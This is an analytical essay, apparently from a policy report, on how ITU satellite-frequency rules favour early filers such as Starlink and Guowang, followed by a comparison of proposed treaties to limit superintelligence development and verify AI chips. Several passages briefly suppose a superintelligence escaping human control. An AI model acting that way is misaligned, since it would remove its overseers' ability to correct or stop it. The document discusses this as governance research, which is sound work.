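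Governments added the last step in 2019 because an operator could previously hold frequencies for thousands of satellites by launching just one. An operator that misses a deadline keeps rights in proportion to the number of satellites it has launched, SpaceNews reported. The ITU cuts the constellation to ten times the number in orbit if the operator misses the first deadline, to twice that number if it misses the second, and to the number in orbit if it misses the third.

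In September 2020 the Chinese government filed for 12,992 satellites for Guowang, the country's state-run broadband constellation, with 6,080 in one set of orbits and 6,912 in another.

| Deadline | Requirement | Satellites needed |
|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | One for each filing | 2 |
| September 2029 | 10% | 1,300 |
| September 2032 | 50% | 6,496 |
| September 2034 | 100% | 12,992 |

*Xingwang Statistics* (Jonathan's Space Pages, 2026), part of astronomer Jonathan McDowell's public catalogue, lists 249 Guowang satellites launched by 22 November 2026, excluding test models. Of these, 113 were launched in 2026, between 10 and 11 a month. Guowang needs to launch about 31 satellites a month to reach 1,300 in time, and then 144 a month to reach the halfway mark.

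At its 2026 pace, Guowang would have about 610 satellites in September 2029. That would fall short of its target, but it would still keep rights to roughly 6,100 satellites, nearly half of what it asked for.

The ITU relies on governments to report their own launches. An ITU table from April 2025 lists 442 satellites for STEAM-1, SpaceX's filing through Norway for 4,408 satellites. That is one more than the first deadline required, although SpaceX had several thousand in orbit by then. The table apparently records what governments declared to meet each deadline, so it is a poor guide to how many satellites are flying.

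Regulators also relax deadlines. Liechtenstein and its American partner, Rivada, asked the ITU for a one-year extension for all constellations. The ITU refused, as Rivada's *Seeking Regulatory Mercy* recounts, but in 2023 it excused Rivada from the first deadline. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, sets its own deadlines. It required Amazon to launch 1,616 satellites by 30 July 2026. Amazon had launched only a few hundred, and the FCC granted it a conditional waiver in June, according to Orbital Radar's *Satellites by country*.

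### Starlink, Guowang and Qianfan

A company backed by the Shanghai city government operates China's other large broadband constellation, Qianfan ("Thousand Sails"). As of 1 August 2026, Jonathan's Space Pages listed 239 Qianfan satellites launched, of which 22 had failed. Xinhua's *Chinese Lijian-2 rocket launches new group of satellites* (2026) reports the launch of 18 more on 3 November. *Beyond Starlink* (York, 2026) gives the numbers of Starlink satellites planned and launched, and *Satellite statistics* (Jonathan's Space Pages, 2026) gives the number working.

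| | Starlink | Guowang | Qianfan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launched | 12,612 (about July 2026) | 288, including tests (November 2026) | at least 257 (November 2026) |
| Working | 11,177 (November 2026) | 282 (November 2026) | 217 (August 2026) |
| Planned | 34,864 | 12,992 | about 15,000 |
| Service abroad | Over 150 countries and territories by late 2025 | No large foreign market yet | Planned in Brazil, Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Türkiye |

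Starlink accounts for about 65 percent of all working satellites. That share alone contributes nearly 4,200 points to a Herfindahl–Hirschman index, more than twice the level at which US antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated. SpaceX launched more than 3,000 Starlinks in 2025, over ten times as many satellites as Guowang has launched in total.

Rockets explain most of this gap. SpaceX reuses its boosters, while a Guowang launch usually carries nine satellites on a single-use rocket. A Chinese expert quoted by Sun (2026) in *China accelerates LEO satellite deployment with two launches in 12 days* said China still lagged in reusable rockets and in the efficient use of launch pads. Qianfan's operator had aimed to launch 324 satellites in 2026, according to China in Space's *Ninth Overall Qianfan Group Delivered Into Orbit From Wenchang*, but the launches counted above add up to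 149 satellites.

Qianfan matters to third countries even at this size. Brazil and Kazakhstan already have Starlink, and a second supplier would give them bargaining power. Third countries also have a power over satellites that they lack over chips, because a satellite company needs a licence from each country where it sells service. South Africa has kept Starlink out under its ownership rules. But *The Washington Post* reported in 2025 that American diplomats had pressed countries facing new tariffs to license Starlink, and Lesotho did so that April.

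### A million data centres in orbit

On 30 January 2026 SpaceX asked the FCC for permission to launch up to one million satellites to serve as data centres. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes SpaceX describing the system as a first step towards a civilisation that can "harness the Sun’s full power". Three days later SpaceX announced that it had bought xAI, Musk's AI company, in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion. Converge Digest reported that the plan was to combine rockets, satellite networks and AI computing in one company. Humain, the Saudi company that buys Nvidia chips under American licences, had put $3 billion into xAI's last funding round before the sale.

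The merged company launches its own satellites, runs its own network, owns data centres and trains its own models, though it still buys chips. It also rents computing to a competitor, Anthropic, which has agreed to use Colossus 1, one of SpaceX's large data centres on the ground. Few companies hold so many layers of AI infrastructure. If the US government wanted to deny a country both connectivity and computing, it could do much of this by ordering SpaceX alone to act.

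The FCC approved Starmind, SpaceX's constellation of up to one million satellites, on 25 November 2026. Xinhua's *U.S. grants SpaceX to deploy 1 mln satellites for data centers* (2026) describes solar-powered satellites that would run AI in orbit and send the results to Earth. *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) lists the deadlines: one satellite by November 2033, 10 percent by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. These intervals match the ITU's. To have 100,000 satellites in orbit by 2035, SpaceX would have to launch about 11,000 a year from now on, roughly the number of Starlink satellites working today.

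Orbital data centres are physically possible, but cooling them and launching enough of them would be difficult. Satellites in certain orbits are in sunlight almost all the time, so they need neither a power grid nor large batteries. However, they can only shed heat by radiating it, because there is no air or water to carry it away. A perfect radiator at 60°C gives off about 700 watts per square metre from each side, so a satellite with 100 kilowatts of chips needs at least 70 square metres of radiator. SpaceX has said that launching a million tonnes of such satellites a year would add 100 gigawatts of AI computing annually. A million tonnes is about 86 times the mass of all the working satellites now in orbit, which McDowell puts at about 11,600 tonnes.

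China has started on a much smaller scale. In May 2025 it launched the first twelve satellites of a planned computing constellation of 2,800. Those twelve could together perform about five quadrillion operations a second, about as many as three Nvidia H200 chips. FCC chairman Brendan Carr presented the Starmind approval as a way to "extend America’s lead in Super Intelligence". Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026) describes an emerging competition with China.

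If orbital data centres work at scale, they will reduce the leverage of countries that now host data centres on the ground. A host can inspect a building, tax it or threaten to cut its electricity, but under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 a satellite stays under the jurisdiction of the state that registered it. The Emirates bargained for American chips partly by offering an energy-rich site, and that offer would be worth less. This is a distant prospect, since SpaceX has until 2033 to operate its first Starmind satellite.

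### China's filings for 200,000 satellites

In the last week of December 2025, a month before SpaceX's application, China filed plans with the ITU for more than 200,000 satellites. CGTN (2026) reports that two constellations, CTC-1 and CTC-2, account for 96,714 each. Both belong to a newly registered research institute in Hebei province. The CTC-1 filing already includes a coordination request, according to a report quoted in Behind the Black's *China proposes building two new satellite constellations, each with about 100,000 satellites*.

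Grey (2026) argues in *The 200,000-Satellite Filing* that a filing for so many satellites is too large to reflect a near-term plan to launch. According to *China with recent ITU filings for 200000 satellites calls for greater transparency*, China's radio regulator calls such filings a routine step that operators must take two to seven years before launch. Both could be right, because an operator that hopes to launch even a tenth of these satellites in the 2030s would have strong reason to file early.

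Very few satellites are needed to hold a claim at first. China needs one working satellite for each of its two filings by the end of 2032, and those two would protect its claims for 193,428 satellites until the end of 2034. It would then need about 19,300 in orbit to keep all of them. SpaceX's licence similarly requires one satellite within seven years and a hundred thousand within nine.

### Early filers and latecomers

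The ITU's rule favors whoever files first. SpaceX's STEAM-1 filing dates from 2014, so Guowang has to work around Starlink wherever the two want the same frequencies. A Kenyan operator that files in 2030 would have to coordinate with both. Even without any agreement to exclude Kenya, each earlier system would leave the operator less room, and it would have to pay engineers and lawyers to negotiate with companies that are in no hurry.

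But almost anyone can file. Rwanda filed for more than 300,000 satellites in 2021, well above China's December total. Rwanda lacks rockets and tens of billions of dollars, however, and without them it loses its rights when it misses the deployment deadlines. The deadlines were meant to stop rich operators from hoarding frequencies on paper, but they also take frequencies away from poor operators, who are the least able to launch on time.

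A latecomer with a rocket programme can evidently catch up under this system, as China once did. It filed for its BeiDou navigation system in April 2000, shortly before Europe filed for Galileo, and both wanted some of the same frequencies. China kept its priority by launching a satellite in April 2007, days before its seven-year deadline.

Governments have changed the rules to help latecomers before. In 1976 Kenya and other equatorial countries claimed sovereignty over the stretch of geostationary orbit above them, about 36,000 kilometres up, where satellites stay over one spot and room is limited. The claim failed, but in 1988 the ITU's members reserved a position and some frequencies there for every country, which they have not done in low orbit.

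Physical space may become a bigger problem than spectrum. The ITU manages radio interference, but no international body decides who may fill which orbit. Satellites can also exchange data by laser, which needs no radio filing, and Starmind would use radio mainly for control and to supplement its other links. Once a company has put 100,000 satellites at one altitude, later operators have to fly elsewhere or avoid them. *SpaceX gets FCC permission to launch another 7,500 Starlink satellites* reports that Viasat, an American competitor, warned the FCC that a bigger Starlink would be better able to "foreclose other operators" from orbits and spectrum. For the million satellites, SpaceX also asked the FCC to waive its usual processing round, in which competitors can apply for the same frequencies at the same time, arguing that a waiver would bring energy-efficient AI computing to customers sooner.

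### Collision warnings

Chinese officials make much the same complaints about Starlink as Viasat does. FeedBagel's *China Files Plans for 200,000+ Internet Satellites Amid Space Resource Concerns* notes that they accused SpaceX of crowding shared orbits at about the time China filed for its 200,000 satellites. They also worry about safety, and in December 2021 China told the United Nations that its space station had moved twice that year to avoid Starlink satellites. The US government replied that neither incident had met its threshold for an emergency warning. Chinese officials said they had emailed the American side and got no answer.

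Such messages matter because a satellite that moves to avoid another can raise the risk of collision if the other moves the same way. Starlink satellites steer themselves and made about 145,000 avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to May 2025, but this works well only if other operators share their plans. In December 2025 a satellite from a Chinese launch passed about 200 metres from a Starlink satellite, and SpaceX complained that nobody had told it the other satellite's path. CAS Space, the launch company, answered that the approach came almost two days after its rocket had released the satellite. Guowang and Qianfan seem to have been more careful. China in Space's *Can China's Mega-Constellations Deploy Their Satellites Faster?* finds that their launches avoided risky approaches to Starlink, unlike Amazon's.

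The two governments have made some progress. In October 2025 a NASA official said that China's space agency had contacted NASA about a possible satellite collision for the first time, asking NASA to hold its satellite still and offering to move China's. The AI incident channel would need to carry messages as short and practical as that one.

American law keeps this cooperation narrow. Since 2011 the Wolf Amendment has barred NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China unless Congress authorises it or NASA certifies, after consulting the FBI, that the work would not leak sensitive technology. The American military can still send collision warnings, and NASA exchanged orbital data with China in 2021 to protect spacecraft around Mars. But the law makes it very hard to set up a joint project such as a shared traffic-control centre. That it remains in place suggests the two governments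 do not intend to divide space between them.

### Why the rule has held

The ITU's system meets the first test for a compact because the United States and China are both parties. It partly meets the second because priority dates and deadlines put latecomers at a disadvantage, although nearly every other state also belongs to the ITU and can use the same procedure. Compliance is easy to check where it matters most, because engineers on the ground can detect interference quickly.

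The rule's long survival is weaker evidence that an AI compact would last than it looks, because an operator that transmits over a competitor's signal usually spoils its own as well. The United States and China have obeyed the ITU mostly when disobeying it would have hurt them. In the repeated game for nuclear suppliers, by contrast, a leader that broke the agreement earned 14 in the first year instead of 10.

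Compliance with ITU rules has been worse where countries or companies gained by breaking them. The ITU's regulations also require a country's permission for satellite terminals on its territory. Iran complained that Starlink terminals were operating there without a licence, and in 2023 and 2024 the ITU's Radio Regulations Board sided with Iran and called on the United States and Norway to act. The ITU had no means of making a great power comply, and terminals in Iran kept working. Those terminals gave many Iranians a way around their government's censorship, which is a good reason to want them.

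Governments will return to these issues at the next World Radiocommunication Conference, in Shanghai in 2027. Ahead of the meeting, the ITU is studying unauthorised terminals and equitable access to certain satellite frequencies. If American and Chinese delegates together opposed reserving low-orbit frequencies for latecomers, that would be better evidence of a compact between the two countries than anything in the current rules.

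## Proposed treaties that would limit who may build advanced AI

No treaty limits who may build advanced AI, but researchers have proposed several. Most of these researchers fear that superintelligence, which they define as a system far beyond human abilities, might escape human control or let its owner dominate everyone else.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that rival powers should agree not to build superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, has drafted such a treaty in full in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an inspection agency, an agreement on chip exports and a joint frontier project led by the United States. In *Superintelligence Strategy*,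 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang doubt that a treaty would halt AI and rely mainly on the threat of sabotage.

| Proposal | Who decides | What it forbids | How it tracks chips | What happens to states that refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Manhattan Trap* | The parties, including the US and China | Projects to build superintelligence | Satellites and spying, backed by auditors and checks on the chips | No set penalty |
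| MIRI's draft | A council of the US and China | Large training runs and research that leads towards superintelligence | Registers, inspectors and factory monitoring | No chips, then sanctions, with force as a last resort |
| Belfield | An agency of US allies, probably without China | Large training runs without approved safeguards | A registry with a number for each chip, and random audits | No advanced chips until they comply |
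| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Each state for itself | Any bid for sole control of superintelligence | Licences, site visits and chips that report their location | Sabotage of the project |

### How a race could defeat its purpose

Katzke and Futerman start from the beliefs of people who want the United States to race, and argue that those beliefs make racing dangerous:

1. Racing makes sense only if the first superintelligence gives its owner a decisive military advantage, and if governments know this.
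2. The advantage has to arrive suddenly, or rivals would keep up. It also has to overcome nuclear deterrence, or rivals could still threaten to retaliate.
3. A rival that expects this will see the project as a threat to its survival and has reason to attack the data centres before the work is finished.
4. The rival might not attack if it didn't understand superintelligence, but then there would be no need to race against it. Data centres of this size are too big to hide. A rival might also hold off because it expected to win, but such a close race would leave no time for safety.
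5. A sudden leap in ability leaves very little time to learn how to control the system. If it can defeat the armies of great powers, losing control of it would be a catastrophe for its owner too.
6. Even if control holds, the few people in command of the system could overpower their own government. An American victory might then end the democracy it was meant to protect.

They conclude that the two powers face a "trust dilemma", in which each would rather hold back if the other does and races only because it fears the other will. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table mistakenly swaps the 2 and the 0, contradicting the text.) If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, the expected payoff is 10*p* for holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, for racing. A government should therefore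 hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will, so even rough verification might be enough.

This conclusion depends heavily on valuing winning alone at 2. A government that valued it at 9 would need at least even odds that its rival was holding back before it held back too, and one that valued it above 10 would race whatever its rival did. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who has written of democracies using AI to achieve "robust military superiority", presumably values winning well above 2. The argument shows that racing is a mistake for anyone who accepts that winning would be so bad, but enthusiasts for the race don't accept that.

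Sceptics also question whether superintelligence would be decisive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) makes a similar case against racing but reports the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. If Fearon is right, states have less reason to race and less need for a drastic treaty. The paper adds that a government that wrongly fears losing its deterrent may still be quick to attack in a crisis.

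### Where the limits would fall

MIRI's draft measures a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. Anyone could carry out runs below 10²² operations without oversight. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The draft would ban larger runs, with exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the ban would start below the amount already used for some existing models.

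These limits would affect far more than a few giant companies. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips would reach the lower limit of 10²² operations in about a week and the upper limit of 10²⁴ in two years. At an illustrative rent of $2 per chip per hour, those runs would cost about $5,600 and $560,000. A university in Nairobi could therefore afford a run large enough to require the consent of two foreign governments, and many medium-sized companies could afford one large enough to be banned for everyone.

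The draft also bans research into better training methods and better AI chips, although MIRI's researchers admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If this continued for five years, a training run at the 10²⁴-operation limit could match one that would have needed about 240 times as many operations at the start. At that rate, after two and a half years, a single chip could do what had initially required 16, the number the draft leaves unmonitored.

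Belfield would allow frontier training under supervision. National regulators would assess the risks of training runs above about 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times MIRI's upper limit, and an international agency would set common safeguards and check that members applied them. The United States and its allies could also move their largest training runs into a joint project with tight security. This could give allies a share in frontier AI, but it would also concentrate most of its development in one place.

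*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the abilities it would ban and neither side could trust the other to stop. The paper describes a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, modelled on nuclear deterrence. A state that saw a rival trying to gain dominance would spy on the project, then secretly damage the training run, then attack its power supply or cooling, and might bomb the data centre if these steps failed. The paper does favour some agreements, including a ban on publishing the weights of models with expert knowledge of viruses.

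A standoff would not require a council, but each government would have to judge for itself when a rival's project had become too dangerous, and a wrong guess could start a war. Only states with strong cyber forces or long-range weapons could take part. Kenya would have no more say than under MIRI's draft, and it would have no treaty rules to appeal to.

### Pressure on states that refuse

Katzke and Futerman expect a treaty to need little enforcement, because no rational government would want to build superintelligence if it trusted the others not to. But this would hold only if every capable government accepted their reasoning. MIRI's researchers estimate that a US–China halt without wider enforcement would last only until the next country caught up, probably within a couple of years.

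Under the draft treaty, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries that stay out, and could also stop renting them computing power. Given credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence, a member could sabotage it, seize the chips or bomb the site, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. The draft forbids members from using such action as a pretext for taking territory or changing a government. It bases these powers on the right of self-defence, but the UN Charter ties that right to armed attack, and a country that hadn't signed the treaty could fairly object that training a model is not an armed attack.

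Belfield proposes withholding advanced chips only from states without approved safeguards, and restoring access once they comply. A state could not escape the rule for long by stockpiling, since new chips make old ones uncompetitive within a few years. Belfield argued in 2024 that the proposal would be gentler on China than the existing export controls because China could regain access by complying. Since January 2026, however, the US government has approved H200 sales to China without asking for rules on frontier training in return, so it has less to offer in such a bargain.

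### What inspectors could check now

Verification would start with finding the chips. MIRI's researchers think intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100s and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. Yet their draft would give members 120 days to register every cluster of more than 16 H100s. Because so many smuggled chips are already in China, a complete register within four months looks unrealistic.

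New chips would be much easier to track because few factories make them. Belfield thinks a registry could begin with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Inspectors would also need access to Taiwan, which neither China nor the United States recognises as a state. MIRI notes in its draft that Taiwan already admits nuclear inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA, although it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

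Inspectors inside a data centre can read the serial number on each chip and compare the total with the register. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also proposes comparing the electricity a site should use with its actual use. A site that declares 10,000 H100s, each drawing 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the cooling, should use about 14 megawatts. If inspectors can predict this only to within 10 percent, 1,000 extra chips could go unnoticed, and those chips could complete a forbidden 10²⁴ FLOP run in about 12 days. Inspectors would therefore need other checks as well.

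*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests several ways to check that countries are complying with a treaty. Security cameras can show whether anyone removes chips or tampers with equipment. Patterns in power use may reveal whether chips are training a model or running a finished one. Inspectors can compare a building with its plans to look for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear sites.

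Under MIRI's draft, checking a declared training run would work like this:

1. Before starting, the operator shows inspectors its code, its data and an estimate of the number of operations.
2. The inspectors check that the run uses only approved methods.
3. They watch the site during training and can ask for copies of the unfinished model to test.
4. They may repeat some of the work to confirm that the chips did what the operator declared.

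A treaty could also require slow connections between chips. Training needs far more communication between chips than running a finished model does, so chips with slow connections can still run models for customers but are not much use for training.

Checking chips remotely would require better hardware. A chip can show roughly where it is by answering a signal from a known place. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of that place, unless someone has copied its secret key. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that firmware updates to existing chips could already make smuggling harder, but doesn't claim that this would be secure. MIRI's researchers cite a 2024 estimate that chips able to resist tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop, and they knew of no significant progress a year later.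 Until such chips exist, inspectors would have to stay at the sites or the chips would have to be switched off.

Some parts of verifying such treaties are getting harder. In August 2025, MIRI's researchers thought existing models couldn't contribute much to building superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. Rendall and colleagues now describe AI coding agents as crucial to AI engineering. Inspectors would therefore also have to check what finished models were working on, which MIRI expects to be much harder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that checks on AI chips would miss training if developers learned to spread it over thousands of ordinary computers.

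### Inspection and secrets

Katzke and Futerman also draw on *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, a 2020 paper by Coe and Vaynman, who had earlier modelled nuclear collusion. Coe and Vaynman found that the main obstacle to arms control is monitoring. Inspectors must see enough to confirm that a state is complying, but what they see may also help its rival attack it. If every inspection thorough enough to confirm compliance would also help the rival attack, both sides keep arming even though a limit would leave them better off.

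Katzke and Futerman conclude that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because military and civilian systems look alike and both are in wide use. They think a superintelligence project would be easier to inspect, since it would need the largest data centres and a government could keep its military systems elsewhere. That separation is doubtful in practice, because the companies that train frontier models also supply the Pentagon. An inspector who reads their code and data will learn information useful to a rival's armed forces.

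The chip register would be sensitive too. MIRI's draft states that gathering chips into declared sites makes them easier to disable, so a state that registered its chips would give its rival a list of targets. The draft would allow lighter checks at military sites, but this would make those sites the best place to cheat. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that an AI system examine the code on site and report only whether the project complies. Each side would have to trust the inspecting system, which would also need verification.

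### Two governments in charge

Third countries might reasonably fear such a treaty as much as the race. Unlike nuclear nonproliferation, which denies them a weapon, limits on AI could deny them a means of invention. If the two leading powers later built superintelligence and stopped other countries from doing the same, those countries might never catch up. Belfield accepts that critics could say the chip agreement unfairly divides states into those allowed a dangerous capability and those denied it.

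Of the four proposals, only MIRI's draft would clearly be a compact between the United States and China, with limits on outsiders and a system of checks. Several of its clauses support the objection. The council can amend the treaty by consensus, so two governments could change the rules for every member, including the rule against building superintelligence. Inspecting a suspected site also requires the council's consensus, and the draft makes no exception when the suspect is a council member, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. Each could still use its own spies and threaten force, but a smaller country would have no veto and, in most cases, no means to make such threats.

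A freeze would also favour companies that already have good models, because they could keep selling them while a French or Indian competitor could not train a better one. But it would bind the United States and China too, and the United States would give up the most by halting its frontier projects. Members could also still buy chips for permitted uses. The objection is therefore more about who can change the ban later than about what it takes away at first.

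### Votes, benefits and end dates

One reply is to widen membership. MIRI's council could admit other states, and Belfield's chip agreement would supply any state that met the safeguards. But members might receive chips without getting a vote, and giving every member a vote would make consensus hard to reach. If each member had a 90 percent chance of agreeing to a change, independently of the others, two members would agree 81 percent of the time and ten members only 35 percent. A compromise would be to leave urgent decisions to a small council but require a broad majority of all members to relax the ban, so that new members would have a say as well as access to chips.

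Sharing the benefits would help countries that care more about hospitals and jobs than about developing frontier AI. Belfield wants the inspection agency to promote access as well as safety, and *Superintelligence Strategy* expresses hope that states will eventually develop superintelligence slowly under joint supervision and negotiate how to share the gains. Such promises depend on the supplier's willingness to keep them, as Anthropic's foreign users found in June 2026. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes the same problem within countries, where a government could later stop sharing the wealth, and suggests giving each citizen control over a portion of computing power. A similar arrangement could work between states if each had chips on its own territory. MIRI's draft, however, allows inspectors to use switches that would let the council disable chips remotely.

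An end date would reassure outsiders that the limits were temporary, but it might not hold. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for an initial 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. A fixed date also gives governments a reason to stockpile and prepare for the limits to end, as the trade truce's deadline does. MIRI's draft treaty is meant to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, possibly for decades, with a review conference every three years. It makes more sense to end the limits when certain conditions are met, such as a long record of success in controlling AI, than on a set date, though the two powers would still decide when that had happened. Independent scientists could make that judgement instead, and the council would have to give a public reason for overruling them.

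MIRI's researchers also argue that an unchecked race would concentrate power far more. If a private company built a superintelligence it could control, they expect that one to ten people might hold more power than any government has ever had. A treaty run by two governments would be preferable to that, even for a country with no vote. But the comparison depends on superintelligence being achievable and decisive. If open-weight models stay within about a year of the frontier, as they have so far, the race will spread much of the technology, and a treaty that stopped them would leave outsiders with less. Even someone who thinks superintelligence is close need not accept every clause of the draft, because a treaty can ban large training runs without allowing two governments to rewrite it on their own.
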